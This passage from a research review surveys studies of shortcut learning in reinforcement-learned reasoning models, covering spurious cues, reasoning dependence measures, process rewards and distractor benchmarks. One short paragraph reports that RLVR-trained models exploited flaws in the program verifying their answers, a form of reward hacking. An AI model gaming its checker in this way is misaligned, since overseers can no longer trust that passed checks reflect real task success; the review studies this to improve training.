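| Preliminary rating | Shuffled | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Repeated sentence | Predictive | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |
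| Repeated sentence | Shuffled | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Letter A or B | Predictive | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| Letter A or B | Shuffled | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.818 |

With every cue, the model trained on the predictive version did better on familiar data and worse after the reversal. Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to distillation, but here outcome-rewarded RL alone produced it. The pattern also fits the hospital example, in which the causal feature leaves some doubt about the answer. The model can't predict people's average rating exactly from the image, so a cue that is right 90% of the time adds information, and the most accurate policy on the training distribution uses it.

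Training with the predictive version of two cues, the source description and the preliminary rating, also hurt models when the cue was missing, so the harm was not limited to misplaced trust. Without the cue, these models scored 0.04 and 0.06 below their controls. They had apparently learned less about judging images because they could already earn much of the reward by following the cue, as gradient starvation would predict.

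The control models show that the same algorithm can also remove a shortcut. Before any RL, changing the preliminary rating from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the model's own rating of the same image by 0.82 points on average. RL with shuffled cues reduced this effect to 0.007 points, while RL with predictive cues increased it to 1.37. Both used the same reward, but following the cue helped the model earn it only when the cues were predictive.

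### Supervised and preference training on the same contaminated data

Neither experiment includes a model trained with SFT on the same cues, so they don't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning is more prone to shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, comparing SFT with two preference methods on three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

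Both preference methods trained the models on fixed datasets rather than on their own attempts, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about RLVR. But it is relevant to one of the two differences between SFT and GRPO, which is whether training penalizes bad responses.

Shuieh and colleagues planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In most cases, the good responses had some irrelevant property, such as containing a certain word. In others, the examples covered only a narrow range of answers. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, first at 10% and then at 90% contamination.

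| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: solution contains a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: answer contains a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: answer contains a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
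| Documents: answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

They conclude that preference methods are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is better for questions about documents. The first conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. SFT's accuracy in mathematics was already low at 10% contamination and rose with more contamination. Something other than the planted pattern must have lowered it, perhaps training on short solutions, which also hurt a model's performance in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

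The last two rows are better evidence that SFT picks up spurious patterns. When 90% of the training answers were "no answer", accuracy fell by 36 points after SFT and 2.5 points after DPO. But the DPO models had scored only about 31% on documents regardless of contamination, so they may have been stable because they learned little from the data. Shuieh and colleagues also used a learning rate about seven times as high for SFT as for DPO, and three passes over the data instead of one, which would make SFT fit both useful and spurious patterns more closely. The 8B KTO model also fell from 29.7% to 6.9% in the "no answer" case.

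On documents, good data helped SFT more and bad data hurt it more. This resembles the trade-off, but the difference in training intensity could explain it.

### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

RLVR can also leave a model's written reasoning with little influence on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues introduced two measures of this. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a form of reasoning dependence. It tracks how the probability of the model's answer changes as the model reads more of its own reasoning. For a chain of thought of $T$ tokens,

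$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes/no distributions with those probabilities. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start, the reasoning changes nothing and the CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, the divergence is about 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second (with logarithms to base 2), which gives a CIR of about 0.27.

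The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is meant to test whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the chain of thought and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is right, so a model that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis can still score well on both if its answer follows from that step.

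Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model on each of 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to write. Tasks that started with high values tended to keep them. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's description of the format.

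Many of these puzzles apparently don't require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained additional models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about five points more accurate than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. A model that can rotate a small grid of numbers in its internal computation doesn't need to write out the steps, so a low CIR isn't evidence of reliance on spurious features.

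RLVR strengthened reasoning on problems that required it. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Among the puzzles, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Fu and colleagues started from the same model, also used GRPO, and concluded that RLVR strengthens causal reasoning. The two studies differ in most other respects.

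| | Fu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | One set of maths problems | One kind of puzzle for each model |
| Test problems | Maths, arithmetic and logic | Puzzles of the same kind |
| Change to the reasoning | Random reasoning replaces it | The reasoning stops early |
| What they measure | Fall in accuracy | Change in the probability of the model's own answer |
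| Misleading hints | Yes | No |

Fu and colleagues base most of their case on the misleading hint. Yu and colleagues didn't test hints, so their results can't contradict this part. The two studies' results on reasoning dependence are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Fu and colleagues' average for this model also fell slightly.

The starting model also matters. In Fu and colleagues' other GRPO run, which started from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, the average effect of random reasoning on addition and multiplication rose from 26.5% to 89.1%. The base model had relied heavily on the hint on these tasks, so it had much more room to improve.

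On competition mathematics, dependence on reasoning rose in Yu and colleagues' experiment but fell in Fu and colleagues' experiment with the same model. The teams disturbed the reasoning in different ways, which could explain the disagreement, because false reasoning can mislead a model that would have done well without any. Li and colleagues' image experiments show how much the method can matter. Before RL, their 7B model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.601. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning about a different image, the correlation fell to 0.053, so by this measure the model depended almost entirely on its reasoning. When they instead used meaningless filler of the same length, the correlation was 0.651, so by this measure the model didn't depend on its reasoning at all.

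After RL on the same set of images, reasoning about the wrong image lowered the model's correlation only from 0.893 to 0.809. RLVR had made the model less dependent on its reasoning, even though the reasoning had become more informative. When the untrained model received the trained model's reasoning in place of its own, its correlation rose to 0.876. The lower dependence looks like a kind of robustness here, since the trained model still relied on the image when the text was wrong. A 32B model remained more dependent on its reasoning, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.393.

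### Restoring the link between reasoning and answer

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For eight of the puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on the reasoning from a few worked solutions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, leaving out the final answers. They then applied RLVR as before.

| Worked solutions before RLVR | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
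| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Training on worked solutions before RLVR is a small amount of distillation, the method that Fu and colleagues blame for weakening causal reasoning. In this experiment it increased both reasoning dependence and accuracy, probably because it gave RLVR some useful reasoning to reinforce.

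The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of the measures to the reward:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

The best weights they found were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. Rewarding either measure generally raised both. Final accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR, even though with $\alpha = 1$ a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Three further runs with the CIR reward, at a slightly lower weight, confirmed this, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. On puzzles where the model started with almost no correct answers, the added reward didn't reliably raise accuracy.

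A model could earn the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, which would let the other model solve the puzzle without reading the question separately. Yu and colleagues checked the results with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and most models trained with the reward still improved on it. The results show that a model can depend on its reasoning without losing accuracy. They don't show how this affects causal robustness, because Yu and colleagues didn't test either remedy on altered problems.

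### When a shortcut is enough to earn the reward

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* offers a theorem about when outcome rewards lead to shortcuts. It treats a problem as a mixture of a causal feature $C$ and a shortcut feature $S$, with $R$ as the reward and $Z$ as the model's internal representation of the problem. The Shortcut Screening Theorem makes two assumptions. The first is

$$R \perp C \mid S$$

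which means that during training, once the shortcut is known, the causal feature adds nothing to predicting the reward. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Then there is a representation $Z^*$ that depends only on the shortcut and is sufficient for the reward, and training tends towards it. For this representation,

$$I(Z^*; C \mid S) = 0$$

so someone who already knows $S$ learns nothing more about $C$ from looking at $Z^*$.

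The last equation is true of any function of $S$ alone, so most of the theorem's content is in its assumptions. In particular, the theorem assumes that the shortcut alone is enough to earn the reward. Using every number in a word problem meets this condition only if the training problems contain no irrelevant numbers. The argument isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since SFT on bare answers would satisfy the same assumptions.

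The condition can also hold because the checker is faulty. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR exploited weaknesses in the program that checked their answers instead of working out the rule they were supposed to find, and that the training signal could directly cause this. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes with the hint or loophole present but fails once it is removed.

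A second theorem in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* gives a lower bound on loss that holds for any number of training examples. If a model relies only on the shortcut, its average loss on altered problems is at least $(1-\eta)\,\delta$, where $\eta$ is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss on the rest. With $\eta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the loss is at least 0.15. More examples of the same kind don't change $\eta$, but different examples could help, as they did in the image experiments when shuffled cues removed the shortcut.

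The accompanying experiment used 472 problems from MATH. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each problem to change a rule of arithmetic. For example, a prompt might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The researchers compared models trained with outcome rewards to models trained with process rewards, which they call outcome supervision and process supervision.

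| Model | Outcome: standard rules | Outcome: altered rules | Process: standard rules | Process: altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.01% | 38.14% | 69.92% | 58.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.24% | 43.64% | 81.06% | 73.35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.44% | 22.03% | 47.80% | 36.78% |

With outcome supervision, the models often restated the new rule but then calculated with the old one. Process supervision roughly halved the gap for Llama and reduced it more for the Qwen models. Accuracy under the standard rules rose slightly, so greater robustness again did not come with lower accuracy.

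The table has no results for the models before RL, so it can't show that the outcome reward created the gap. All three models learned the usual order of operations in pretraining, and they might have failed just as often before RL. Some altered problems may simply be harder. The researchers also say little about how they trained the models, so it's hard to know what differed between the two versions besides the type of supervision.

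Memorised answers could also widen the gap, as they may have done on MATH500-Noop. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that even rewards unrelated to reasoning quality can make a contaminated Qwen model more likely to retrieve memorised answers. But memorisation by Qwen probably isn't the main explanation here, because Llama-3-8B lost 53% of its original accuracy under outcome supervision, while the Qwen models lost 44% and 45%.

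The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity on problems with altered rules, such as a plus sign standing for multiplication. In the outcome-supervised models, the classifiers could identify the printed symbol from the first layer on, but identified the operation it stood for no better than chance. In the process-supervised models, they could identify the operation in the deeper layers. This fits the theorem but is hard to reconcile with the test results, since a model with no trace of an altered rule could hardly solve 43.64% of the altered problems. The classifiers may have missed information that the model stored in a more complex form.

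### Rewarding the steps

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* uses another theorem to suggest why process supervision should help. If a shortcut can produce the right answer but not valid steps towards it, rewarding valid steps rules the shortcut out. The penalty for needless tool calls is similar because it also depends on what the agent does on the way to the answer.

The process reward model that scores the steps can be wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model directly to maximise these scores is unstable, because its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained to score. Ye, Yu and colleagues instead used the scores only to select training examples, keeping correct responses whose steps score well and incorrect responses whose steps score badly, in balanced numbers. This selection excludes responses that reach the right answer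 through faulty steps, which would otherwise earn the full reward. The method improved both final accuracy and the quality of the intermediate steps.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem that process reward models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. Its method compares the scores of wrong attempts with one another instead of using them directly. For example, if two wrong attempts score 0.8 and 0.6, subtracting their mean leaves +0.1 and −0.1, so wrong attempts as a group get no net benefit from sounding plausible. Accuracy rose on several maths tests.

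The potential gain from rewarding valid reasoning as well as correct answers depends on how often a model reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that this was extremely rare on MATH-500, where a model is unlikely to guess the right number. It was common when models had to say which of two responses was better, because a model with a flawed critique can still pick the right one. Outcome rewards are therefore a less reliable sign of valid reasoning in tasks with few possible answers, such as yes/no logic questions, than in most mathematics.

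A model can write only valid steps and still rely on a shortcut. If every number in a training problem belongs in the calculation, a model that habitually uses every number writes valid steps, and those steps earn full process reward. When a problem contains an irrelevant number, the habit lowers the outcome reward, so it is discouraged even without a process reward.

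## Tests with irrelevant information, and training against it

Some researchers add irrelevant information to problems to test finished models. Others add it to training problems to see whether a model can learn to ignore it without losing accuracy on ordinary problems.

### GSM-NoOp and its successor

Later tests of this kind followed the design of GSM-NoOp, the 2024 benchmark that the kiwi problem comes from. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a single irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and that showing the models worked examples with similar clauses did little to help. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

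*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write new clauses for 945 grade-school problems. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4o, whose accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study. At first, the drops were about as large as in 2024.

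But many of the new clauses were ambiguous. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the points total. The researchers had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, label each clause, and kept only the 117 problems whose clauses it labeled irrelevant. One of these problems was about buying fewer than 50 items, and its added clause mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more. On these 117 problems, all three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

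This is good evidence that ambiguity inflates the drops on such tests. The same doubt applies to MATH500-Noop. But the filter may have removed difficult clauses along with unfair ones, because a clause that leads one language model into a wrong calculation is likely to look relevant to another. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. A second auditing model often disagreed with the first and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were again indistinguishable from zero.

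The researchers extend their argument to clauses about unusually small fruit, since a reader may wonder why anyone would mention the size if it didn't matter. The argument is less convincing for the kiwi problem, which asks how many kiwis Oliver has, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

### Long and misleading contexts

Models lose more accuracy when the irrelevant material is long. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) placed three kinds of distractor before the questions in eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", which resemble the question but contain nothing useful. Most were over 12,000 tokens long. An automatic check removed distractors that changed or revealed the answer.

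Random documents lowered the average score by a relative 7.6–64.2%, random chats by 16.1–29.2%, and hard negatives by 30.3–80.6%. The table shows the results for hard negatives. It lists the 2025 AIME contest separately because that is the only mathematics test in the set.

| Model | Average: clean | Average: hard negatives | Relative drop | AIME 2025: clean → hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
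| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38.3% | 87.7 → 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 34.2% | 76.0 → 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 30.3% | 93.0 → 90.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 35.0 | 40.5% | 56.0 → 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 32.7 | 43.9% | 82.7 → 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 80.6% | 41.0 → 26.7 |

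Much of the distilled model's 80.6% drop comes from how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores, so it is weaker support for Fu and colleagues than it looks. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The distilled model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of its low average. With an ordinary mean, its relative drop is about 45%, still the largest of the seven. On AIME, the distilled model lost 35% of its original score, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, a newer version of its teacher, lost 46%.

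Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts added, such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model put far more attention on these facts in wrong responses than in correct ones. This doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake might return to the irrelevant facts as a result.

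Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives present, the longer responses were less accurate on every test. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this pattern because the comparison is between responses to the same question, but confusion could cause both the extra length and the errors.

### Whether more accurate models are more robust

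Lee and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on clean tests doesn't guarantee robustness, but it does predict accuracy on the noisy versions. Across the seven models in the table, the correlation between the clean and hard-negative averages is 0.99, or 0.94 without the weakest model. All seven lost between 22 and 30 points, so the distilled model's relative drop is the largest partly because its clean average was the lowest.

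Researchers had already seen this pattern in image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers on familiar and shifted data. They found that, for many kinds of shift, classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the relation was close to linear. It was weaker for some shifts, including certain artificial image corruptions and tissue images from different hospitals.

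A rising line across models is evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but some training methods could still produce less robust models than others. If distillation strengthens spurious features, distilled models should fall below the line, meaning they are less accurate on altered problems than other models that do equally well on the originals.

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested a second group of models on two sets of Bangla word problems with added distractors. A native speaker with mathematical training checked that the distractors didn't change the answers. There were three kinds, which in the kiwi problem would be the number of kiwis Oliver's sister picked, the weight of each kiwi, and Oliver's cancelled plan to pick 20 more. The first kind, quantities belonging to someone else, caused the most errors.

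Adding distractors lowered the accuracy of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. Four of the five standard models lost more, between 22.5 and 40.7 points. The fifth lost 18.1 points on one set of problems and 3.2 on the other, where it had scored only 26.4% without distractors. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens per problem as the standard models. Distractors roughly doubled the length of their responses, from an average of 1,802 tokens to 3,534 for Qwen3-8B on the larger set.

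Models that were more accurate on the original problems were mostly also more accurate with distractors, but there were clear exceptions. Two of the standard models scored 53.7% and 53.9% on the original problems in the larger set. With distractors, one scored 13.0% and the other 35.8%. Among the models Lee and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had similar clean scores on AIME, but hard negatives lowered the first model's score by 34.6 points and the second's by 3.3.

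None of these results isolates the effect of the training method, because released models also differ in other ways, such as size. Lee and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust, with little further gain beyond 14 billion parameters.

### Supervised training with graded distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of word problems that a program generates from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The program first fixes the path that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes that no step on the path uses, and then turns the graph into sentences in shuffled order.

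In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets there are. The solution path goes from 3 to 4 to 16, which counts as 1 because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5 to keep numbers small. A distractor states that the number of seafood supermarkets is the sum of the other three quantities. In a two-step problem, light distraction means up to two distractor nodes, medium means three or four, and hard means at least five.

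The program has the correct path, so it can check every step of a response. Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy on five-step problems fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors hurt accuracy more when problems required more steps, which supports the earlier caution that difficulty alone can affect the relative drop.

Yang and colleagues then trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems with worked solutions, varying only the distractors. Familiar test problems had up to 15 steps, like those in training, and longer ones had 16 to 22. The table shows the share of problems in which the model got every step right.

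| Distractors in training | Familiar length: clean | Familiar length: distractors | Longer: clean | Longer: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Training with hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on familiar problems with distractors, while accuracy on clean ones held steady. Training with light distractors raised accuracy by 29 points on problems with distractors but lowered it by almost 15 points on clean ones. A developer who had tried only light and medium distractors could easily have concluded that improving robustness always lowers accuracy on clean problems.

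The relative drop in accuracy is 56% after clean training, 4% after training with light distractors and 5% after training with hard ones. Light distractors look best by this measure, even though hard ones gave higher accuracy in every column.

Yang and colleagues infer that difficult distractors matter more than varied ones, because the mixed set did worse than the hard set. But it isn't clear why light distractors should hurt performance on clean problems, and the training sets may have differed in other ways. The experiment also used only one small model. Still, all copies of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the same kind of training that Fu and colleagues blame for spurious features, and changing the problems was enough to remove most of the sensitivity to distractors, much as varied prompts did for Lin and colleagues.

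In 5.4% of the problems with distractors, the copy trained on clean problems chose the right quantities but calculated wrongly, compared with 1.5% for a copy trained on problems with distractors. Irrelevant information can therefore cause arithmetic errors even when the model doesn't use it in the calculation.

The longer problems contained the same kind of distractor as the training problems, in sentences from the same templates, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could ignore an unfamiliar kind. Even the best copy solved only 18.6% of the longer problems that contained distractors. That rose to 24.2% when a process reward model, trained to recognise steps that use irrelevant quantities or contain wrong arithmetic, chose among several possible next steps. This search also slightly raised accuracy on familiar problems, but it requires the model to generate many steps that are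 then discarded.

### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues used a broader training set to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It covered mathematics, coding, science and conversation, and included all three kinds of distractor. Some problems also came with a hint, which gave useful background but not the answer.

In one version of the training, GRPO rewarded only correct, well-formatted answers. Another version added a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful passage, which Lee and colleagues call the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). A judge model compared the copy or paraphrase with the original passage. RARE resembles the penalty for needless tool calls. The table gives the average score on the eleven tests with hard negatives.

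| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO | After GRPO with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues tested three models with three kinds of distractor, making nine comparisons. SFT lowered the average score in eight of them, GRPO raised it in eight, and GRPO with RARE raised it in all nine. The largest gain they report, from 35.7 to 55.5 for the 4B model with random documents, is too high, because the eleven scores they list have a harmonic mean of about 44.7.

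This comparison favours reinforcement learning, as Fu and colleagues would expect. It seems to conflict with GSM-DC, where supervised training worked well, but there Yang and colleagues trained a small model and tested it on the same kind of problem. Lee and colleagues started with capable reasoning models and tested them on subjects and formats that training could make them forget. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, which may itself have caused forgetting, as it did for Piskorz and colleagues.

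Lee and colleagues report that training with RARE also raised accuracy on the clean versions of the tests, so part of the gain with distractors may come from better reasoning in general. On AIME with hard negatives, GRPO alone raised the 4B model's accuracy from 14.4% to 27.2%, and GRPO with RARE raised it to 25.5%. The extra reward made little difference there, probably because the contest problems came with no useful passage to find.

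The training and test distractors came from different sources but were of the same three kinds, and the same procedure produced the hard negatives in both. RARE also makes training take more resources. Someone must supply a useful passage for each problem, and the judge model took up four of the eight GPUs used to train the smaller models.

### Marking irrelevant quantities

Al Nazi and colleagues changed the form of the solution instead of adding distractors to the training problems. Their models write a graph that labels each quantity as a distractor or not, and a program calculates the answer from the graph. They trained two Gemma-3 models on 3,000 graphs from GPT-4.1, then applied GRPO with a reward for graphs that run and give the right answer.

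| Model and method | MGSM: original | MGSM: distractors | MSVAMP: original | MSVAMP: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chain of thought | 54.8% | 26.3% | 60.7% | 28.8% |
| 4B, graphs after SFT | 40.4% | 25.1% | 65.0% | 42.4% |
| 4B, graphs after SFT and GRPO | 54.8% | 31.4% | 70.3% | 42.9% |
| 12B, chain of thought | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| 12B, graphs after SFT | 70.0% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 65.4% |
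| 12B, graphs after SFT and GRPO | 78.4% | 64.0% | 78.8% | 66.8% |

After SFT alone, accuracy on the original problems fell on MGSM and rose on MSVAMP. After GRPO, accuracy on the original problems was at least as high as with an ordinary chain of thought on both tests, and accuracy with distractors was higher in every case. The chain-of-thought models had no comparable training, so some of the gain may come from practice with mathematics. In a separate comparison, Al Nazi and colleagues removed only the labels from the training graphs. The 12B model's accuracy with distractors on MSVAMP was then 60.4% instead of 65.4%, while its accuracy on the original problems hardly changed.

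GRPO did not make these models less sensitive to distractors. The 12B model's relative drop in accuracy stayed between 15% and 19%, and the 4B model's rose from 38% to 43% on MGSM and from 35% to 39% on MSVAMP. Fu and colleagues saw sensitivity fall sharply, but the lack of improvement here is what the account of outcome rewards predicts. The training graphs from GPT-4.1 contained an average of 0.21 distractors per problem, compared with 2.7 in the altered tests. If the GRPO problems were similar, the reward could seldom train the models to ignore distractors.

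The trained 12B model was nearly as accurate overall as Qwen3-8B (69.4% against 71.4%) and used far fewer tokens per problem (359 against 3,128). The method suits word problems that break down into a few arithmetic operations, but it would be hard to extend to geometry or proofs.

### A model that learns to distract itself

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful once a model has learned to ignore them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, therefore had one model play two roles, an adversary that writes misleading hints and a reasoner that solves problems with and without them. For each problem $q$, the reasoner first makes eight attempts without a hint. The adversary writes two hints, and the reasoner makes eight more attempts with each. The adversary's reward for a hint $h$ is the fall in the reasoner's success rate:

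$$R(q,h) = \hat p(q) - \hat p(q,h)$$

If the reasoner succeeds in six of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the reward is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If it succeeds only once without the hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125, so the adversary gets little reward from problems that are already too hard. The reasoner trains with GRPO on attempts both with and without the hint.

The adversary learned to write hints that start with a sound step and then add a false one. One contest problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 keep their value when read in a base one higher than their largest digit. For example, 72 read in base 8 is 58, so it doesn't count. Single-digit numbers keep their value, and longer numbers do so only if they contain a 9, which gives 279 in all. The false step in the hint was that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 keep their value. The trained reasoner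 rejected this step and reached 279 in one response, but answered 271 in another.

Accuracy on unaltered problems rose. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests without hints. The DAPO model was trained on ordinary problems with the same budget, using a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
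| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

Scores also rose on tests published after the starting models, so memorised problems can't explain the gains. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 5.3% to 17.8%. Extra attempts don't explain the gains either. In a separate comparison after 40 hours on the same hardware, training with hints beat DAPO even when DAPO made 24 ordinary attempts per problem to match the total number of attempts.

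Zhang and colleagues also tried hints written before training. These helped, but less than hints that changed as the reasoner improved, even when the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. Gemini's hints lowered the reasoner's success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of training steps in the first half of the run and 1.0% in the second. The evolving hints did so in 18.4% of steps in the first half and 20.4% in the second.

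To test whether the robustness extended to other distractors, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write distracting text for three more tests, using instructions unrelated to those used in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's loss fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and from 19.0 to 16.2 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. On GSMIR, which adds irrelevant sentences to grade-school word problems, the loss was 3.0 before training and 3.1 after. GSMIR is the closest of these tests to the kiwi problem, but the starting model lost so little there that it had hardly any room to improve.

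Accuracy also rose on reworked competition problems, from 73.9% to 79.1% on the harder set and from 93.9% to 97.4% on the easier one. These robustness results don't include the DAPO model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hints and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

With two hints per problem, the method requires three times as many full attempts per training step as ordinary GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation by dropping problems that the model solved every time, with and without hints. By step 206 they had dropped 52% of the problems, which they estimate saved up to about a third of the run's computation.

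The hints also mislead models that were not part of the training. When Zhang and colleagues added the 4B adversary's hints to problems from seven tests, GPT-5.1's average fell from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. On a set of olympiad-style problems, Gemini's score fell by 12.9 points.
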